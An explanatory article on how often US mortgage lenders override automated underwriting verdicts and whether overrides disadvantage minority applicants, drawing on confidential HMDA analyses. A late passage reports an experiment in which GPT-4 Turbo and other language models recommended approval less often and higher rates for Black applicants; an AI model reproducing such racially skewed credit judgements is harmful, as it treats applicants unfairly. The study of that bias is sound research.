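# Automated underwriting verdicts and loan officer overrides in credit decisions

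## How often lenders depart from the verdict

An underwriting engine is software that assesses a credit application and returns a verdict, such as approve or refer, which a person at the lender may follow or override. Many US mortgage lenders use engines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In US mortgage lending, a loan officer deals with the applicant and assembles the file, and an underwriter usually makes the final decision, although at some lenders one person does both jobs.

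Since 2018, US mortgage lenders have had to report both their underwriting engine's result and their own decision for each application. This requirement comes from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), a 1975 law that makes lenders disclose their mortgage business so that the public and regulators can see whom they serve. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes the rules under the act, expanded the list of required items in 2015, and most of the additions took effect on 1 January 2018. According to the CFPB's review of that rule (2023), each record now includes the engine's name and result, the credit score, the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments over monthly income) and the combined loan-to-value ratio (all debt secured by the property over the property's value). Lenders must also give at least one reason for every denial, which used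 to be optional. They can choose credit history, debt-to-income ratio, collateral, insufficient cash, employment history, mortgage insurance, unverifiable information or an incomplete application, or select "other" and type an explanation.

Because each record contains both the automated verdict and the lender's decision, anyone who holds the records can count overrides. A lender makes a high-side override by denying an application with an approving verdict, and a low-side override by approving an application with any other verdict.

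### Who can do the counting

The public cannot count overrides from the released HMDA data. Under the CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019), the agency removes the engine's result before release to protect applicants' privacy. It also removes the credit score, the property's address, the dates of application and decision, the loan officer's identifier, and any free text the lender entered for the engine's name or the denial reason. Loan amounts and property values appear only as the midpoint of a $10,000 band, and debt-to-income ratios are exact only from 36% up to 50%. An outsider can therefore learn that a lender ran an application through Fannie Mae's engine and then denied it for insufficient cash, but not whether the engine had approved it. Counting overrides requires the confidential version of the file, which economists inside the Federal Reserve System have used.

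Some lenders leave the engine's result out of the confidential file as well. In 2018 Congress exempted small banks and credit unions from the new fields, and the CFPB (2019) wrote the exemption into its rule. The exemption applies to institutions that made fewer than 500 closed-end mortgages (ordinary loans, as opposed to credit lines) in each of the two preceding years. A lender that makes fewer than 25 of these loans a year reports nothing. The CFPB raised that threshold to 100 in 2020, but a federal court struck down the increase in 2022.

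The CFPB estimated from 2020 figures that 3,210 banks and thrifts and 1,713 credit unions meet the 25-loan minimum, but only 627 banks and thrifts and 334 credit unions reach 500 loans. About 4,000 institutions can therefore probably omit the verdict. In 2018 and 2019 they accounted for under 3% of the applications in the initial sample of the main study of the data. But personal judgement may matter most at these small lenders, where the data are thinnest, because at many of them the loan officer who meets the applicant also makes the decision.

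### The counts for 2018 and 2019

That study is *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper by three Federal Reserve economists (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024). The *Journal of Finance* published the final version (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) with the same headline estimates. The raw counts are in the working paper's appendix.

The researchers began with 14.9 million applications to buy or refinance an owner-occupied single-unit home, leaving out any that the applicant withdrew or never completed. They kept only 30-year fixed-rate loans of ordinary size, either conventional or backed by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) or the Department of Veterans Affairs, and dropped records with missing credit data. They then kept only applications run through one of three engines: Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor or the FHA's TOTAL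 scorecard. That left 8,975,213 applications, about 60% of the starting number.

In the study, an "engine denial" is any result short of "accept/eligible" or its equivalent. By that definition, the engines would have denied 6% of applications, while the lenders denied 10%. The engine's verdict differed from the lender's decision on 9% of applications.

The appendix splits the files by verdict. Lenders denied 6.9% of the 8,372,025 that an engine had approved and 60.4% of the 572,131 that it had not. Multiplying out gives the full table, rounded to the nearest thousand:

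| | Lender approved | Lender denied | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine approved | 7,794,000 (87.1%) | 578,000 (6.5%) | 8,372,000 (93.6%) |
| Engine did not approve | 227,000 (2.5%) | 346,000 (3.9%) | 572,000 (6.4%) |
| All | 8,021,000 (89.7%) | 923,000 (10.3%) | 8,944,000 |

The two kinds of override, 6.5% and 2.5%, add up to the published 9%, which is a useful check on the reconstruction. (The split covers slightly fewer files than the full sample.)

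High-side overrides, in which the lender denies an applicant despite an approving verdict, outnumbered low-side ones by about five to two and accounted for roughly 63% of these lenders' denials. Applicants with an approving verdict were still much more likely to be approved, because lenders followed 93% of those verdicts and overrode about 40% of the adverse ones.

The 9% disagreement rate is a poor measure of how far lenders defer to engines. Both approve nearly everyone, so they would agree on most files even if lenders ignored the engines. A lender who approved every file would have disagreed with the engine on only 6.4% of them, less than the actual lenders did. The two conditional rates, 7% and 40%, are more informative.

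The 40% figure also needs careful reading, because an engine checks both whether the risk is acceptable and whether the loan fits the programme, and a file that fails either check counts as an engine denial. A lender that keeps a sound but ineligible loan on its own books has not disagreed with the engine about risk. A "refer" result leaves the file for a person to assess under written rules rather than denying it, and some of those files should pass. Lenders also use the engines for loans they mean to keep. Bhutta and colleagues report that 77% of loans still held by the original lender at the end of the year had gone through an engine, and that about 90% of such loans had a positive result, so the remaining tenth or so are low-side approvals.

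The verdict tracks the lender's decision more closely than any other single item in the record. The CFPB fitted a simple model of denials to about 6 million applications from 2019, then removed one variable at a time. It scored each version with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the model ranks applications no better than chance and 1 if it ranks every denied application above every approved one.

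| Model | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| All variables | 0.71 |
| Without loan-to-value ratio | 0.71 |
| Without credit score | 0.70 |
| Without debt-to-income ratio | 0.68 |
| Without engine result | 0.62 |

Underwriters would produce this pattern if they followed the engine, but also if they read the same documents and reached the same view without it. A ranking exercise cannot separate the two explanations.

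Override rates almost certainly differ a good deal between products. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022) used the confidential file for 2018 to 2020 to study about 6.1 million applications for a highly standardised loan, a conventional 30-year home-purchase mortgage with a credit score of at least 620, a loan-to-value ratio of at most 97% and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 50%. Almost 96% of the loans first went through a government-related engine, and lenders denied 3.8% of applications. High-side overrides are a subset of denials, so they cannot exceed 3.8% of applications in that market, compared with 6.5% in the broader sample.

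Refinancing and FHA loans probably account for much of the difference. In the broader sample, lenders denied 6.6% of applications for loans to buy a home, 13.9% of those for plain refinancings and 19.8% of those for cash-out refinancings, in which the owner borrows more than the old balance and takes the extra in cash. Among purchase loans, they denied 10% of FHA applications and 5% of conventional ones.

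### The same table for Black and White applicants

Bhutta and colleagues report the three main rates for each racial group, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The engines withheld approval from 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants, while lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The lender's decision differed from the engine's verdict for 15% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants.

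Those rates are enough to recover the four cells. Let *L* be the lender's denial rate, *E* the engine's and *D* the rate of disagreement. High-side and low-side overrides together make up *D*. The difference between them is *L* − *E*, because files that both sides denied cancel out. Hence:

high-side share = (*D* + *L* − *E*) / 2

low-side share = (*D* − *L* + *E*) / 2

Each published rate could be off by half a point either way, so each cell could be off by as much as 0.75 points. The last two rows of the table show the resulting ranges in brackets.

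| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Both approved | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| High-side override | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Low-side override | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Both denied | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| Denied, of files the engine approved | 11.0% (10.2–11.8) | 5.8% (5.0–6.5) |
| Approved, of files the engine did not approve | 39% (35–43) | 50% (39–61) |

Lenders denied Black applicants with an approving verdict almost twice as often as they denied White applicants with one. Rounding cannot explain the gap, which must be between 3.7 and 6.8 percentage points. The paper's own comparison, which uses the unrounded records, puts it at 5.0.

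In the unrounded records, White applicants whom the engine had not approved were 2.7 percentage points more likely than Black applicants in the same position to get the loan anyway, with a standard error of 1.1 points. This low-side gap is about a quarter of the 11 points that the table's rounded rates suggest. The unrounded figure is the one to use, because the rounded rates are consistent with anything from a 26-point White advantage to a 4-point Black one. When the engine turns away only 5% of a group, half a point of rounding changes the rate a lot.

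The choice of denominator can also reverse the low-side comparison. As a share of all applications, low-side overrides were more common among Black applicants (5.5% against 2.5%) because the engines approved a smaller share of them. As a share of the files that needed an override, low-side overrides were less common among Black applicants.

These gaps don't account for differences in credit score, debt or down payment, so they are not yet evidence of bias. They also exclude the 1.2 million applications with no race on record, for which the lender's decision differed from the automated verdict 12% of the time.

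### Why many departures are not second opinions

It is tempting to read 578,000 high-side overrides as 578,000 occasions on which a person looked at the engine's assessment and thought it too generous. The true number is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Bhutta and colleagues set out the reasons in a pair of equations:

engine's result = *g*(*X*, *u*)

decision of lender *i* = *h*ᵢ(*X*\*, *u*, *w*, *r*) + *e*

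*X* stands for the risk factors in the HMDA record, such as the credit score, and *u* for those that the engine uses but the record lacks, such as cash reserves. The lender applies its own standards *h*ᵢ instead of the engine's *g*, and it works from *X*\*, the facts after checking. It may also weigh factors outside the engine's data (*w*) and, illegally, race (*r*). The last term, *e*, is human error. Only some of these differences amount to a second opinion in the everyday sense, where someone weighs the same facts differently or knows something more about the borrower.

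Some overrides occur because verification changes the figures the engine used. Suppose an applicant states an income of $6,000 a month and will owe $2,400 a month in debt payments, a ratio of 40%, and the engine approves. The payslips then support only $4,500, which raises the ratio to 53%, and the underwriter denies the loan. This counts as a high-side override, yet the engine might well have refused the same application had it started from the right income. A low appraisal similarly raises the loan-to-value ratio. An applicant who never produces missing bank statements can also be counted as a high-side override, if the lender records a denial instead of closing the file as incomplete. Most of this checking happens after the engine returns its result, so some disagreements of this kind are to be expected.

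Overlays, which are a lender's own rules added on top of the engine's, differ from loan officer overrides because nobody judges the applicants individually. If an engine accepts a credit score of 600 and a lender requires at least 640, the lender denies everyone in between. Lenders have reason to set such rules even when a government programme carries most of the credit risk, because the programme can sue them or make them buy back a defective loan.

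Firm-wide policy seems to matter a lot. Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by its tendency to deny White applicants, after allowing for the engine's result, credit score, debt, down payment and other factors. The chance of denial was 13 percentage points higher at the strictest third of lenders than at the most lenient third. White applicants at the strict lenders had slightly higher credit scores on average, 718 against 712, so these lenders were not drawing visibly weaker applicants. Such a wide gap between firms is hard to explain if overrides depend mostly on individual underwriters' hunches, although firms may also differ in how thoroughly they check documents.

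Fintech lenders, which automate more of the process, denied 9% of conventional purchase applications when the average across all lenders was 5%. This also suggests that loan officers overruling the software is not the main source of refusals, although the figures count denials rather than overrides, and the applicants may differ.

The reported denial reasons could settle some of this, but Bhutta and colleagues tabulate them for all denials together, including files that an engine had not approved. Anyone with access to the confidential records could isolate the approved files and count how many of the 578,000 followed from a failed verification, a low appraisal or missing papers. The count would still be rough, because lenders report the reasons themselves, the rule requires only one reason, and "other" often comes with only a statement that the lender does not extend credit on the terms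 requested. For now, 6.5% is best treated as an upper limit on how often someone at a lender judged an applicant too risky after the engine had approved them.

Low-side overrides look more like judgement. In the paper's example, an underwriter overlooks a blemish in a credit history because the applicant has explained it adequately, and no engine receives that kind of soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data. But the 2.5% also includes ineligible loans that lenders chose to keep and referred files that passed under the written rules, so it too is an upper limit on judgement-based overrides.

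Override counts miss human influence when there is no lending decision to compare with the automated verdict. For example, a loan officer may talk a weak prospect out of applying, or an applicant may give up partway through a request for more documents.

### Later years and other kinds of credit

Lenders had to report the same fields for 2025 as for 2024, according to the FFIEC, the council of federal regulators that publishes the data. In March 2026, the CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* announced the release of records from about 4,768 lenders, again modified for privacy. The public records leave out the underwriting engine's result, so they cannot be used to update the 9% figure.

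The override rate may well have changed since the study period, because Fannie Mae has since revised its engine. It added rent payment history as a factor and replaced a factor for self-employment with a broader one for variable income. These changes can affect which applicants the engine approves, and therefore how often lenders depart from its verdicts.

HMDA covers only credit secured by a dwelling, so it yields no override rate for credit cards, car loans or unsecured personal loans. The mortgage figures would be a poor substitute because two of the main sources of disagreement in mortgages, low valuations and overlays on an outside party's standard, have no close equivalent in credit cards. A card application involves no appraisal, and no outside buyer or insurer supplies the underwriting engine.

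## Whether overrides disadvantage minority applicants

Raw gaps in overrides cannot show bias on their own, because the applicants the software approves range from barely acceptable to spotless. If the Black applicants it approves are closer to the approval threshold on average, lenders with stricter rules will refuse them more often even without considering race. Economists therefore compare applicants who match on everything in the record except race, and call the remaining gap excess denials. That gap measures disparate treatment (treating applicants differently because of a protected trait such as race) only if the record contains everything relevant that the lender saw. It never quite does, and researchers disagree mostly about what is missing.

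### The Boston study

Early HMDA records showed that lenders denied minority applicants more often, but did not include credit histories, debt burdens or loan-to-value ratios. According to the Boston Fed (2020), lenders argued that this missing information explained the gap. Four of its economists tested the argument by asking Boston-area lenders for the missing data.

*Mortgage Lending in Boston*, by Munnell, Browne and colleagues, circulated in 1992 and appeared in revised form in the *American Economic Review* in 1996. Minority applicants in the study had heavier debts, higher loan-to-value ratios and weaker credit histories on average, and these accounted for a large part of the difference in denials. But even after adjusting for these factors, the denial rate for Black and Hispanic applicants was about 8 percentage points higher than for white applicants.

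The racial gap in approvals arose among applicants with flaws in their files. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* reported that 97% of minority applicants with unblemished credentials could expect approval, but most applicants of any race had some flaw, and lenders had considerable discretion over whether to overlook it.

Critics objected that the study omitted variables, used the wrong model, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosure. Browne replied in *Mortgage Lending in Boston? A Response to the Critics* that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage in 1990 after allowing for the concerns of some of the strongest critics.

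### What remains after the engine's verdict

Bhutta and colleagues did a similar analysis of the confidential HMDA records for 2018 and 2019, but they also controlled for the underwriting engine's verdict, which the Boston study did not. The table gives the gap in denial rates between each group and White applicants, in percentage points.

| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender denials, no controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
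| Lender denials, same engine verdict | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lender denials, full controls | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Engine denials, no controls | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Engine denials, full controls | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The full controls compare applicants within narrow cells defined by credit score (mostly in 10-point bands), debt-to-income ratio (in single points between 30% and 60%) and loan-to-value ratio. They also adjust for income, loan amount, whether there is a co-applicant, the county and month, and the lender. In the lender rows, they include the engine's verdict as well.

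The automated verdict accounts for 4.8 points of the 9.1-point Black-White gap and the other measured factors for 2.3, leaving 2.0 unexplained. The unexplained gap is a quarter of the Boston figure. Because both studies had detailed underwriting data, Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall to better compliance with fair lending law.

Two other possible flaws matter little. The first is that dropping files with no engine result could hide discrimination, because minority applicants were more likely to have such files and lenders usually denied them. Without controlling for the verdict, however, the Black-White gap is 2.7 points with those files and 2.4 without them. The second is that the gap could reflect lenders avoiding whole neighbourhoods. Comparing only applicants from the same neighbourhood lowers the gap from 2.7 points to 2.3, so such avoidance explains little of it.

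Black applicants were denied more often than White applicants whether or not an engine had approved their files. Among files the engine had approved, the gap in denial rates shrinks from 5.0 percentage points to 1.8 with controls. Among files it had not approved, the gap goes from 2.7 points to 3.0. Lenders were therefore more willing to deny Black applicants than White applicants after an engine approval (a high-side override), and less willing to approve them without one (a low-side override).

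The high-side gap affects far more people. Of the roughly 676,000 Black applicants in the sample, about 580,000 had an approving verdict and 95,000 did not. The 1.8-point gap on approved files therefore amounts to about 10,500 extra denials over the two years, and the 3.0-point gap on the rest amounts to about 2,800. High-side overrides thus make up nearly four-fifths of the unexplained denials. The high-side gap is also larger relative to the usual denial rate. Lenders denied under 7% of engine-approved files, so 1.8 points is more than a quarter of that rate, while 3.0 points is small compared with the 59% they denied among the others.

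### Using the race-blind engine to look for missing risk

The engines receive neither race nor neighbourhood, but they withhold approval from Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than from White applicants with the same recorded credit score, debt and down payment. The difference should come from something that the engines use and the HMDA record lacks, such as cash reserves or details of the credit history. The gap widens as credit scores fall, and lenders' excess denials of Black applicants are also highest at low scores.

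The inference could be wrong because a person assembles the file. A loan officer who puts less effort into a Black applicant's paperwork might leave out a source of income or a savings account, and the engine would then produce a racial gap without receiving race. Bhutta and colleagues partly tested this by using a federal survey of recent mortgage borrowers to compare the income borrowers reported with the income their lender had used. Black borrowers were no more likely than similar White borrowers to report more income than the lender had used, and Hispanic and Asian borrowers were less likely to. The test covers only income, and the survey excludes everyone whose application failed.

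The gap in the underwriting engine's verdicts is close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so unmeasured factors of the kind an engine considers cannot explain much of their excess denials.

### The lender-strictness test

Risk factors missing from the data can matter even when the engine's verdict is among the controls, because some lenders add overlays, which are requirements stricter than the engine's. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score, debts and down payment, and an engine approves both, but one has six months of mortgage payments in savings and the other has one. A lender that requires two months will deny the second. If Black applicants more often have little savings, this lender will show excess denials of Black applicants even if it applies the rule to everyone, and a lender without the rule will not.

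This leads to a testable prediction that excess denials should be largest at the strictest lenders. For each of the 100 largest lenders, Bhutta and colleagues estimated strictness and excess denials of each minority group. They measured strictness as before, from White applicants alone, so that any mistreatment of minorities would not affect it. Their estimates of excess denials accounted for how each lender weighs credit score, debt and down payment.

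For each group, at least 85 of the 100 lenders had positive excess denials, and at least ten had 4 points or more. Stricter lenders tended to have more excess denials, with correlations of 0.63 for Black applicants, 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Excess denials of Black applicants averaged 0.7 points at the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third.

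The test assumes that a lender's strictness reflects its policy rather than unusually weak applicants. The engines apply the same formula whichever lender submits the file, so if strict lenders attracted people with hidden weaknesses, the engines would deny their applicants more often than the recorded facts predict. They did not, for either Black or White applicants. The unexplained Black-White gap in engine denials was 1.9 points at strict lenders and 1.5 points at lenient ones, a difference well within chance.

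It also assumes that a lender that is strict with the typical White applicant is strict with the typical Black applicant too. To check this, the researchers measured strictness again among White applicants with lower incomes and credit scores, and among Black applicants alone. Both new measures closely tracked the original.

Even after these checks, stricter lenders could have more excess denials without any risk missing from the data. Suppose every lender discriminates to the same degree, denying Black applicants 1.2 times as often as matching White applicants. A lender that denies 5% of White applicants would then have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that denies 20% would have a gap of 4 points.

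The actual figures are close to that pattern. White applicants' overall denial rate was 8%, and adding each third's average strictness suggests White denial rates of very roughly 4.5% at lenient lenders and 17.5% at strict ones. The excess denials of 0.7 and 3.8 points are then about 16% and 22% of the White rate. So the correlations fit both race-neutral overlays and a modest bias that operates wherever a lender has reason to deny an application. The Hispanic and Asian correlations are hard to attribute to the engine's unmeasured factors, since the engine gap for those groups is about zero. They would have to reflect something outside the engine's data, such as how easily applicants can document their income.

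The researchers also tested whether stricter lenders make safer loans. Using public records on FHA and Department of Veterans Affairs loans, they matched 48 lenders to the share of their loans that fell at least 60 days behind within a year. Stricter lenders had a smaller share of late loans, and it was still somewhat smaller after allowing for credit score, debt and down payment. Their extra refusals evidently reflected some real risk that the record misses. But the loan records could not be linked to individual HMDA applications, so the researchers could not check whether the additional Black applicants refused by strict lenders were riskier than the White applicants those lenders accepted.

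The 2.0-point figure probably overstates disparate treatment of Black applicants at the point of decision, because the engine gap is direct evidence of risk that the figure doesn't account for. The size of the overstatement is unknown.

### Paperwork and service

Two of the reasons lenders gave, "incomplete application" and "unverifiable information," account for a substantial share of excess denials in all three minority groups, especially among Hispanic and Asian applicants. Most of the work of completing and verifying an application happens after the engine has returned its verdict, which may be why these two groups have excess denials from lenders but almost none from engines.

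For Black applicants, lenders also often cited credit history and debt-to-income ratio, even though the comparison matched applicants on credit score and debt. This could be innocent, because a credit score doesn't summarise everything in a credit report, and a lender that denies an application for several reasons has to list only one. Bhutta and colleagues still suggest that regulators look more closely at lenders that cite credit history more often for Black applicants than for White applicants with identical scores.

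Missing paperwork may not be a neutral reason for a denial, because whether a file is complete depends partly on how much help the applicant gets. In the federal survey of recent borrowers, Black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays (the average was 21%) and 4.5 points more likely to have had their closing date postponed (the average was 16%). About 78% of all borrowers were very satisfied with their lender, but the share was 7 points lower among Black borrowers and 11 points lower among Asian borrowers than among similar White borrowers.

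These applicants all got their loans. If applicants who were denied had similar experiences, some of the excess denials that lenders attribute to paperwork began with poorer treatment. A regression based on the file as it stands cannot distinguish an applicant who had no documents from one whose missing documents nobody followed up on.

Other tests found less evidence of discrimination. To see whether lenders discouraged minorities before a formal application, Bhutta and colleagues compared the number of mortgage applications with the number of credit checks that lenders had run on existing mortgage borrowers. They found no consistent pattern. Excess denials were no larger in counties where four lenders dominated the market, though lenders with less competition should lose less by discriminating. Excess denials were slightly larger in areas where people made more racially charged Google searches,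 but so was the unexplained gap in the verdicts of the engine, which cannot respond to local hostility.

### The end of the month

*Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) compares approval rates across the weeks of the month, using confidential HMDA records for 2018 to 2022. Applications arrived steadily through the month, with no change in racial mix or average quality, but about half of all loans closed in the last week. With controls for the engine's verdict and applicants' credit score, debt and down payment, the approval rate for Black applicants was 2.4 percentage points lower than for White applicants in the first week and about 1.6 points lower in the middle weeks, with no gap in the last week.

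The three economists have changed how they interpret the narrowing of the gap, or at least how they describe it. *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, their earlier paper on data from 1994 to 2018, argued that monthly volume quotas leave loan officers less room for subjective judgement as the deadline approaches. It therefore treated the part of the gap that closes as a measure of discrimination, estimated at 3.5% to 5%, at least half of the observed gap. The 2026 paper replaces that one and does not present its estimate as a measure of discrimination. It instead emphasises that Black applicants run into more errors and delays, that fixing these takes effort, and that loan officers have most reason to make that effort when a quota is about to fall due.

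Some of the evidence fits the effort explanation well. The gap narrowed by a further 0.5 to 1 point among officers who had made fewer loans in the previous month than most of their colleagues, and so presumably felt more pressure. In older records that include repayment, loans to Black borrowers that closed in the last week of the month tended to perform relatively better than those from earlier. If officers had met their quotas by pushing through weak files, the late loans should have performed relatively worse.

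But HMDA data record the date of a denial, while for a successful application they record the closing date, not the date on which the underwriter approved it. Delays alone can therefore create a pattern like this one. Suppose a lender approves 900 of 1,000 applicants in each group every month, and its 100 denials fall evenly, 25 a week. If 180 White borrowers but only 150 Black borrowers close in the first week, because more Black borrowers' files are held up, the approval rate for that week is 88% for White applicants and 86% for Black applicants. Although the lender has treated both groups alike, a two-point gap appears at the start of the month and disappears later.

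Giacoletti and colleagues also consider whether Black borrowers choose to close late to save money. A late closing reduces the interest due up front by about $460 for the median loan, but Black borrowers did not respond to this saving more than others did. The gap also narrowed for refinancings, which don't involve moving house. After accounting for borrowers' preferences in several ways, they conclude that those preferences explain less than half of the narrowing. Delays that borrowers did not choose remain a possible explanation, and they also report that Black borrowers were 7 percentage points more likely to have their closing delayed. Records of underwriters' approval dates would help settle this.

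Re-timing cannot explain why Black applicants have a lower approval rate over the whole month, but it makes the monthly pattern an unreliable measure of how much of that average gap is due to bias.

### Why the estimates seem to disagree

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, a paper by two economists at a federal bank regulator, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Bhutta and colleagues did from the same two years of records. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) found denial gaps that remained "economically meaningful" after controls for credit score, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio and other characteristics. They also found that even a missing factor as closely tied to both race and approval as the credit score would not be enough to explain the gaps away.

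The two results are compatible. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev ask whether missing factors could explain the whole gap, while Bhutta and colleagues claim only that such factors explain some of it. The samples also differ, since Lewis-Faupel and Tenev include many loans outside the standard 30-year fixed-rate market and are not limited to files that went through a government-related engine. They say explicitly that they are not testing for discrimination. They treat their gaps as an upper limit on its effect across the market, because the gaps also include things like differences in the products people apply for.

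The month-end study sorts credit score, debt and down payment into five bands each, while Bhutta and colleagues use dozens of narrow ones, so applicants in the same band can differ more in risk. Those differences could inflate the 2.4-point gap in the first week, but not the change in the gap from the first week to the last, because the mix of applicants hardly varies over the month.

Recent estimates of the gap that allow for credit score, debt and down payment are closer to each other than the studies' conclusions suggest. Researchers mainly disagree about whether a gap of this size reflects savings and paperwork they could not observe, or lender staff doing less for some applicants than for others.

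### Who the loan officer is

In US mortgage lending, the loan officer's identity seems to matter quite a lot, even though the officer usually doesn't make the final decision. Giacoletti and colleagues found that underwriting data, location and similar controls explained 29% of the variation in decisions. Adding the lender's identity raised this to 34%, and adding the individual loan officer's identity instead raised it to 39%.

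Frame, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders*, matched applications to the officers who handled them. Minority borrowers were less likely to complete an application, to be approved if they did, and to take up a loan. All three gaps were smaller when the officer was also from a minority, and minority borrowers' loans defaulted less often in those cases.

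The lower default rate suggests that minority officers understood their applicants better or helped them prepare stronger files, although default records cannot show which. If the officers had simply persuaded underwriters to accept weaker applicants, defaults should have risen. Either explanation would also account for how loan officers can influence overrides without the power to approve loans, because they affect what the underwriter sees and whether a problem gets fixed before it leads to a denial. Few applicants benefit, however. Minority officers handled 15% of loans, while minorities made up 39% of the population, according to Vickery's (2022) discussion of an early draft.

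### Neutral overlays on government-backed loans

Tests for disparate treatment exclude the effect of any rule that a lender applies to everyone. In the first table, the controls beyond the engine's verdict account for 2.3 points of the Black-White gap. Part of that comes from differences in where people apply and to which lenders, and part from overlays on credit score, debt and down payment. The 2.0-point estimate does not count denials caused by these overlays, although they also override an approving verdict and could be about as numerous as the unexplained denials.

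An overlay has a disparate impact if it falls more heavily on a protected group, such as Black applicants, without sufficient business justification. Lenders usually argue that stricter rules reduce defaults, and the loan-performance check supports this. But on a government-backed loan, the lender does not bear most of the cost of a default.

In an invented example, a lender earns $4,000 from making a loan, and a default causes a loss of $60,000. If the lender bore the whole loss, it would break even at a default rate of 4,000 / 60,000, or 6.7%, and would have good reason to refuse riskier applicants. If a government programme covers 95% of the loss, a default costs the lender only $3,000, which is less than it earned, so expected default losses don't justify refusing any applicant, however risky.

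The lender's remaining risk is having to buy back a defective loan. If that happened after one default in five, the average default would cost the lender $14,400 and the break-even default rate would be 28%. An overlay that turns away people with a 10% chance of default would then protect the programme but cost the lender money. The overlay would be profitable only if buy-backs were much more common or defaults brought other costs, such as litigation.

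Fewer late payments therefore only partly justify stricter standards. A full justification would also have to account for the lender's own loss on the loans it would otherwise have made, which no study here measures. Bhutta and colleagues also note that stricter standards may not be entirely justified when the government takes most of the risk. A lender could reply that it cannot predict which defective loans the programme will return, and that a simple cutoff is cheaper than arguing about each one.

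### Whether removing the person removes the bias

Bhutta and colleagues found that excess denials of Black applicants were 1.9 points higher at fintech lenders than at other lenders. This is the opposite of what we would expect if biased people caused the excess denials, because fintech lenders automate more of the process. The differences for Hispanic and Asian applicants were small enough to be due to chance.

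However, fintech lenders also deny more applicants of every race. On conventional purchase loans, their excess denials of Black applicants were 2.3 percentage points, against an overall denial rate of 9.0%. Across all lenders, the figures were 1.5 points and 5.1%. Excess denials were a little over a quarter of the overall rate in both cases, so fintech lenders appear no better or worse than the rest once their higher denial rate is taken into account.

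Evidence from another dataset is more favourable to automation. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority applicants had less access to credit than otherwise identical White borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. Where lenders used automated underwriting, these disparities in access were smaller, but disparities in cost were slightly larger. Lenders choose how much to automate, so neither comparison shows what would happen if a given lender removed its staff from the decision.

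In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment to test whether large language models, the general-purpose text-predicting software behind chatbots, treat otherwise identical Black and White applicants differently. They took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA data and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or White and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Versions of an application with the same credit score differ only in race, so unobserved differences in risk cannot explain any difference in the model's answers.

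The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. Being labelled Black had about the same effect on approval as a credit score 120 points lower. As in the human data, the approval gap was wider for weaker applications, reaching 13.3 points at a credit score of about 654. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, and most recommended approval less often. One of the exceptions was a Meta model that approved every application, so it could not show an approval gap.

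No lawful underwriting system would contain a field for race, so a second, more realistic version of the experiment replaced the racial label with names that most people associate with Black or White Americans. The gaps fell to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. Using the name of a city with many or few Black residents changed the interest rate by 0.06 points and had no clear effect on approval.

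Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 percentage points to 0.14. Citing fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. When Bowen and colleagues gave the model 1,000 real approved loans with no racial information, its suggested rates tracked those of actual lenders and showed no racial gap after allowing for credit risk.

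The main experiments date from April 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to underwrite mortgages with an off-the-shelf chatbot, but their experiment isolates the effect of the inputs. Fannie Mae's engine and GPT-4 Turbo both work without a loan officer's prejudices, but the engine's design excludes race and neighbourhood, while the language model receives whatever is in the prompt and may respond to a name. A lender that gave such a model the whole file, including the applicant's letter explaining a missed payment, would give it many more clues to race than the experiment did.

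## Comparable applications decided by people and by machines

Accuracy, like racial gaps, is a reason to care who makes a credit decision. Several researchers have compared loans that people chose with loans that software chose or could have chosen. These comparisons mostly measure the effect of replacing people with software. Neither reviews the other's decision, whereas a person overriding software starts from its verdict. An underwriter who does worse than the software when working alone might still improve its verdicts by catching a few obvious mistakes, while one who does better alone might make them worse by changing the wrong ones.

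### A randomised experiment in car lending

The strongest evidence comes from *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), which studies a large US auto lender that serves mostly people with weak credit. The lender works through car dealers, who send each buyer's application to several lenders at once. Lenders that want the loan bid for it by naming their terms. The underwriter therefore decides both whether to bid and what interest rate to offer.

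In 2013 the lender launched a system that could do the underwriter's whole job, but kept its human underwriters. It randomly assigned each incoming application to the system or a person, with a 50% chance of each. Random assignment makes their results directly comparable, which they normally aren't because lenders tend to give easy applications to software and difficult ones to people.

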